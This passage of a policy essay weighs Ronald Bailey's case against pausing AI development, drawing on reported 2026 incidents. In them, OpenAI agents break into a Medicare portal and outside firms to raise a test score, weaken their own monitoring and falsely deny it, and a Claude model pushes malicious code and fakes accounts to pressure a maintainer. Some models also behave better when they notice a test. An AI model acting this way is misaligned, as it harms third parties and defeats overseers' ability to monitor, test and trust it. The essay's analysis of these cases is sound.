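He could hold both views without contradiction by recommending trial and error for systems like GPT-4 and a halt before superintelligence. He would then need a way to tell when to stop, and he never offered one. In the 2024 column, Bailey endorsed a proposal by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, to treat algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and act on actual evidence of harm. He made no exception for superintelligence, and he thought product liability and other existing law were already enough to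 deal with harms from AI. Liability law works well for defective cars, but it can't address a disaster that leaves no one alive to sue.

Bailey does not seem to have said since then that he has changed his mind. In June 2026, the newest columns on his Reason page were about Thomas Jefferson, mosquitoes, athletes who use performance-enhancing drugs, and an obesity treatment.

### The errors of 2026

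By then his method was being tested in practice. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In June one agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

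Bailey can fairly point out that Australia recovered. An error with minor effects that leads a government to plan new rules is roughly what he and Altman had in mind, although Bailey would not welcome the rules. The case fits Hanson's view less well, because he expected failures to harm mainly AI firms and their customers. Learning was also slow. Whatever OpenAI knew in June, the people responsible for the portal could learn nothing from the breach for about three months.

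Two later cases are more troubling than the break-in. OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that the company thought the cause might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The lack of an explanation weakens Chilson's claim that engineers understand the parts of an agent that pursue goals. The cases also weaken the argument for trial and error, because developers can't correct faults they don't see.

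The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that it can be hard to tell whether a correction has worked. During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, as Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), so this was not a fault in ordinary use. The institute then replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, its report from the same month, found that they attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. If they behaved better because they recognized the test, the result is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

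The lessons also go out of date quickly. METR, which measures what AI can do, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks models can complete in half of their attempts is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the hours a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. At that pace, tasks become about 1.8 times as long in three months, the time Australia waited, and ten times as long in a year. Farmers were still spraying DDT when the evidence of its harm arrived, but evidence about an AI model may arrive after a much more capable one has replaced it.

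These measurements make Hanson's timing look poor. In 2023 he thought human-level AI was "probably many decades" away. METR put the length of task AI could complete at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That month the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But excited reports about AI have been wrong before, including those that led Hanson to leave graduate school in 1983 to work on it, and some informed people still doubt such forecasts. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build a superintelligence at all.

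In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most important open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI, which gives both sides some support. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an imaginary AI called Sable takes over the world, and Kraus mentioned that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. The proof should alarm anyone who in 2023 expected decades of warning. But no takeover followed, so an AI apparently needs more than mathematical ability to become like Sable, and developers still have systems they can learn from.

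Hanson asked why anyone should design controls for AI "before we know much about those failure modes". Regulators now know a fair amount about agents that break into portals and weaken their own monitoring, so his reason for waiting mostly no longer applies to such agents. It still applies to a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky objects that the first chance to observe such a failure may also be the last.

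## Would a pause have held, and what would it have cost?

Bailey's March column closes with three practical objections: a moratorium would delay benefits for little gain in safety, China would probably not join, and Western laboratories were "surely" more likely than authoritarian ones to develop powerful AI safely. He gave no figures or examples to support these objections, but part of his forecast came true.

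### Why nobody paused

The Future of Life Institute's staff had suggested basing the limit on computing power, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an MIT physicist, later explained how governments might police it. Few companies make the chips, and the data centres that use them are big enough to detect from space. A limit on training runs would therefore have been easier to enforce than most rules about software, at least for some years.

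But nobody took the first step toward a pause. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one when asked about the letter on a podcast that week. A year later, Aguirre (2024) complained on the institute's behalf in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

In September 2023, Tegmark said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He told The Guardian (2023) that many executives privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". A lab that stops by itself loses ground and gains little safety, because its rivals go on training. Every lab may therefore keep training even if all of them would prefer a general halt.

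So Bailey was right that the pause wouldn't work, and its organiser partly agreed with him. But Bailey was discussing a moratorium that governments would have imposed on all the labs at once, which no government tried. The labs' refusal to stop voluntarily is weak evidence about that kind of moratorium.

The institute did have a precedent. In 1974 biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. Participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975, and the work resumed. The institute's staff credited the conference with "leading to huge progress in biotechnology", so a short halt need not do much harm. The biologists had less to lose, though, since Genentech, which built its business on the technique, was not founded until 1976, while the AI labs were already competing for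 a market by 2023.

### Would six months have made AI safer?

Some people who feared AI far more than Bailey did also doubted that a six-month pause would help. Scott Alexander summarised an online debate among them in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers couldn't find one person to argue for the six-month pause the letter proposed. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case a pause might have stopped nothing.

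A pause could even have done harm. Chips would have kept getting faster and cheaper, and when the pause ended the labs could have used all the new hardware at once, so AI would have advanced in one jump instead of several small steps. The debaters called this problem compute overhang. Since trial and error depends on small steps, this is a better argument for Bailey's position than the ones he gave. But a pause would also have given researchers six more months to work out how to control AI, and governments six more months to prepare.

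Alexander also described a "surgical" pause, in which developers would stop only when dangerous AI was close, so that researchers had advanced models to study. By that standard, spring 2023 looks much too early. But it is hard to know when that point has come, and Yudkowsky had warned that a lab might pass it without noticing.

One lab did eventually pause on its own. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bailey had praised OpenAI for wanting to "proceed cautiously rather than pause", but a developer can do both. OpenAI made an error, noticed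 it and paused because of it, which is roughly how trial and error should work.

### The labs ask for brakes

The Future of Life Institute's next big petition, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence with no six-month limit. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and reported polling in which about two in three American adults wanted no superintelligence at least until it was proved safe. Critics including the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details on how to carry out a ban.

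Ball was working for OpenAI by the following July, when he and 1,223 other employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about that gap. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a count he quoted, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, but only 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. Some signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nate Soares, who had signed the 2023 letter, thought the new one understated the danger.

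More than three years after Bailey wrote that a pause wouldn't work, the employees, who were building the most advanced AI, agreed that nobody had the means to make one work. Bailey had treated that as a reason to drop the idea, while they wanted to develop the means.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must pace their development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, doubted whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid to capture the regulators. Amodei has also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's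 *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That is less than half as long as the pause Bailey opposed, but it would recur with every new model.

Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying customers (Associated Press, in Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and argued that the labs could hold safety talks without one. If the subscribers win, the voluntary pause that the 2023 signatories wanted to try first may be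 illegal, and only governments could organise one. This obstacle, which Bailey didn't foresee, supports his headline.

Bailey's magazine, Reason, still publishes doubts that governments can control AI. Steven Greenhut wrote there in September that legislators who struggle to reform the Department of Motor Vehicles' computer systems cannot impose meaningful controls on AI that even its makers don't understand. But earlier that summer the American government had shown that it could at least hold models back. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were restricting the use of finished models, not training, and had published few rules for doing so. Still, a government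 that can impose such restrictions could probably stop a handful of domestic training runs.

Congress has not yet given the government clear power to impose a pause. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double five times over those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

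### Would China have joined?

When critics worried that other countries would catch up during a pause, the Future of Life Institute's staff replied that six months was too short for that. This is harder to believe now than it was in 2023, because the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. If American labs stopped alone for six months, they could lose most or all of their lead. Amodei accepted this limit in his essay, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Alexander had made the same point about the surgical pause, joking that a two-year lead would allow a pause of 1.9999 years.

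Yudkowsky shared some of Bailey's doubt about voluntary agreement. He wrote that a plan that required every country to sign up would not be viable, so he wanted the willing countries to use force against the rest. But in his example the willing countries are Britain, the United States and China, and the holdout is Russia. He was counting on the Chinese government to see that a superintelligence would kill people in China too.

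Tegmark also thought Bailey's kind of worry was "overhyped", and said technology lobbyists used it to block regulation. He pointed out that China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had. He argued that the Communist Party was terrified that a Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow the Party.

Some Chinese statements in November 2026 fit his view. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The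 same month, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Neither the essay nor the announcement is an offer to stop training.

The American and Chinese governments did at least set up a dialogue on AI risks in September, along with a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, while the Chinese one uses "AI". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation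 and competition* (2026). Neither side has promised to slow down. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Xi Jinping called at the September summit for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said of its regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is".

Bailey may well be right that China would refuse a moratorium. But he wrote as though Western governments would be willing, and in 2026 the American president has been at least as reluctant as China's.

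Bailey's "surely" about Western laboratories is harder to assess. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal both came from OpenAI, an American company. But outsiders know about these failures partly because OpenAI disclosed them, and a Chinese lab might have kept quiet. Who builds AI first matters enormously if the danger is a government using it to watch and silence its citizens, but the builder's nationality matters much less if the danger is an AI that nobody can control. Yudkowsky wrote that such a technology "can have no true owner".

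### What would a halt have cost?

Bailey claimed that a moratorium would "certainly" delay the benefits of new AI systems. This is close to Wildavsky's point that old dangers remain when people aren't allowed to try the inventions that would reduce them. But the signatories exempted existing models and narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, so the moratorium would have delayed only the benefits of models more powerful than GPT-4.

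Aguirre went further and argued that there was no reason to think advances in health care, science or productivity required vastly more powerful systems. That now seems wrong, at least for science, because nobody was going to prove the Riemann hypothesis with GPT-4. Even so, a six-month pause in 2023 would only have moved the proof from November 2026 to about May 2027, or somewhat earlier if faster chips had let the labs catch up. A delay of that length does little harm in mathematics, but patients often can't wait six months for a treatment, so lives are a better test of the harm a pause would have done.

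Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would eventually save 3 million lives a year, roughly one in twenty of the world's deaths. A six-month pause would delay the whole benefit by half a year, and 1.5 million more people would die. That is about 0.02% of the world's 8 billion people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.02 percentage points. A thirty-year halt, Yudkowsky's rough minimum for solving the safety problem, would lose 90 million lives, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 1.1 percentage points.

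The difficulty depends on how much risk there is to cut. The table uses three estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, two from the 2022 forecasting tournament and one from Alexander.

| Estimated risk of extinction | Share of the risk a six-month pause must remove | Share a thirty-year halt must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 5% | More than all of it |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 0.6% | 38% |
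| 33% (Alexander) | 0.06% | 3.4% |

Someone who agrees with the superforecasters should reject the thirty-year halt even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Someone who agrees with Alexander could accept it for a modest gain in safety, and Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, would give the losses from delay little weight. The six-month pause is much easier to justify if it improves safety at all, which the debaters doubted. Bailey therefore argued from the losses in March, against the six-month pause, where that argument is weak, and dropped it in July when he discussed a halt that might last sixty times as long.

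Yudkowsky's halt could do more harm than the one in the example, because he wanted to shut down the large GPU clusters, which might have ended existing AI services too. Halts can also outlast their purpose. Matthew Barnett, one of the debaters in Astral Codex Ten's summary, gave examples of supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, and of nuclear regulation so strict that for decades almost nobody built a plant. Alexander thought that a world which never got AI had more than a 50% chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century, most likely through engineered diseases. But he didn't expect a total stop to last, because training methods keep improving and people could eventually train a dangerous model on a laptop. When he put drastic limits on computing power into a forecasting tool, the arrival of transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070, a delay that happens to match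 Yudkowsky's thirty years.

Economists have compared growth with the risk of extinction more carefully. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford considered an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. As people get richer, extra money adds less to their lives and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using the AI. If each doubling of income is worth the same to them, they should stop after about forty years, when the chance that AI has killed everyone reaches one in three. If the value of extra income falls somewhat faster, they should stop after four or five years, at a risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives as well as make them richer. This supports Bailey, whose case is strongest if the benefits delayed by a pause include cures.

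Counting future generations strengthens the case for a pause. Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, a thirty-year delay would do almost no harm. The harm is much easier to see for people alive now, many of whom would die during those thirty years. Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology might have saved some of them.
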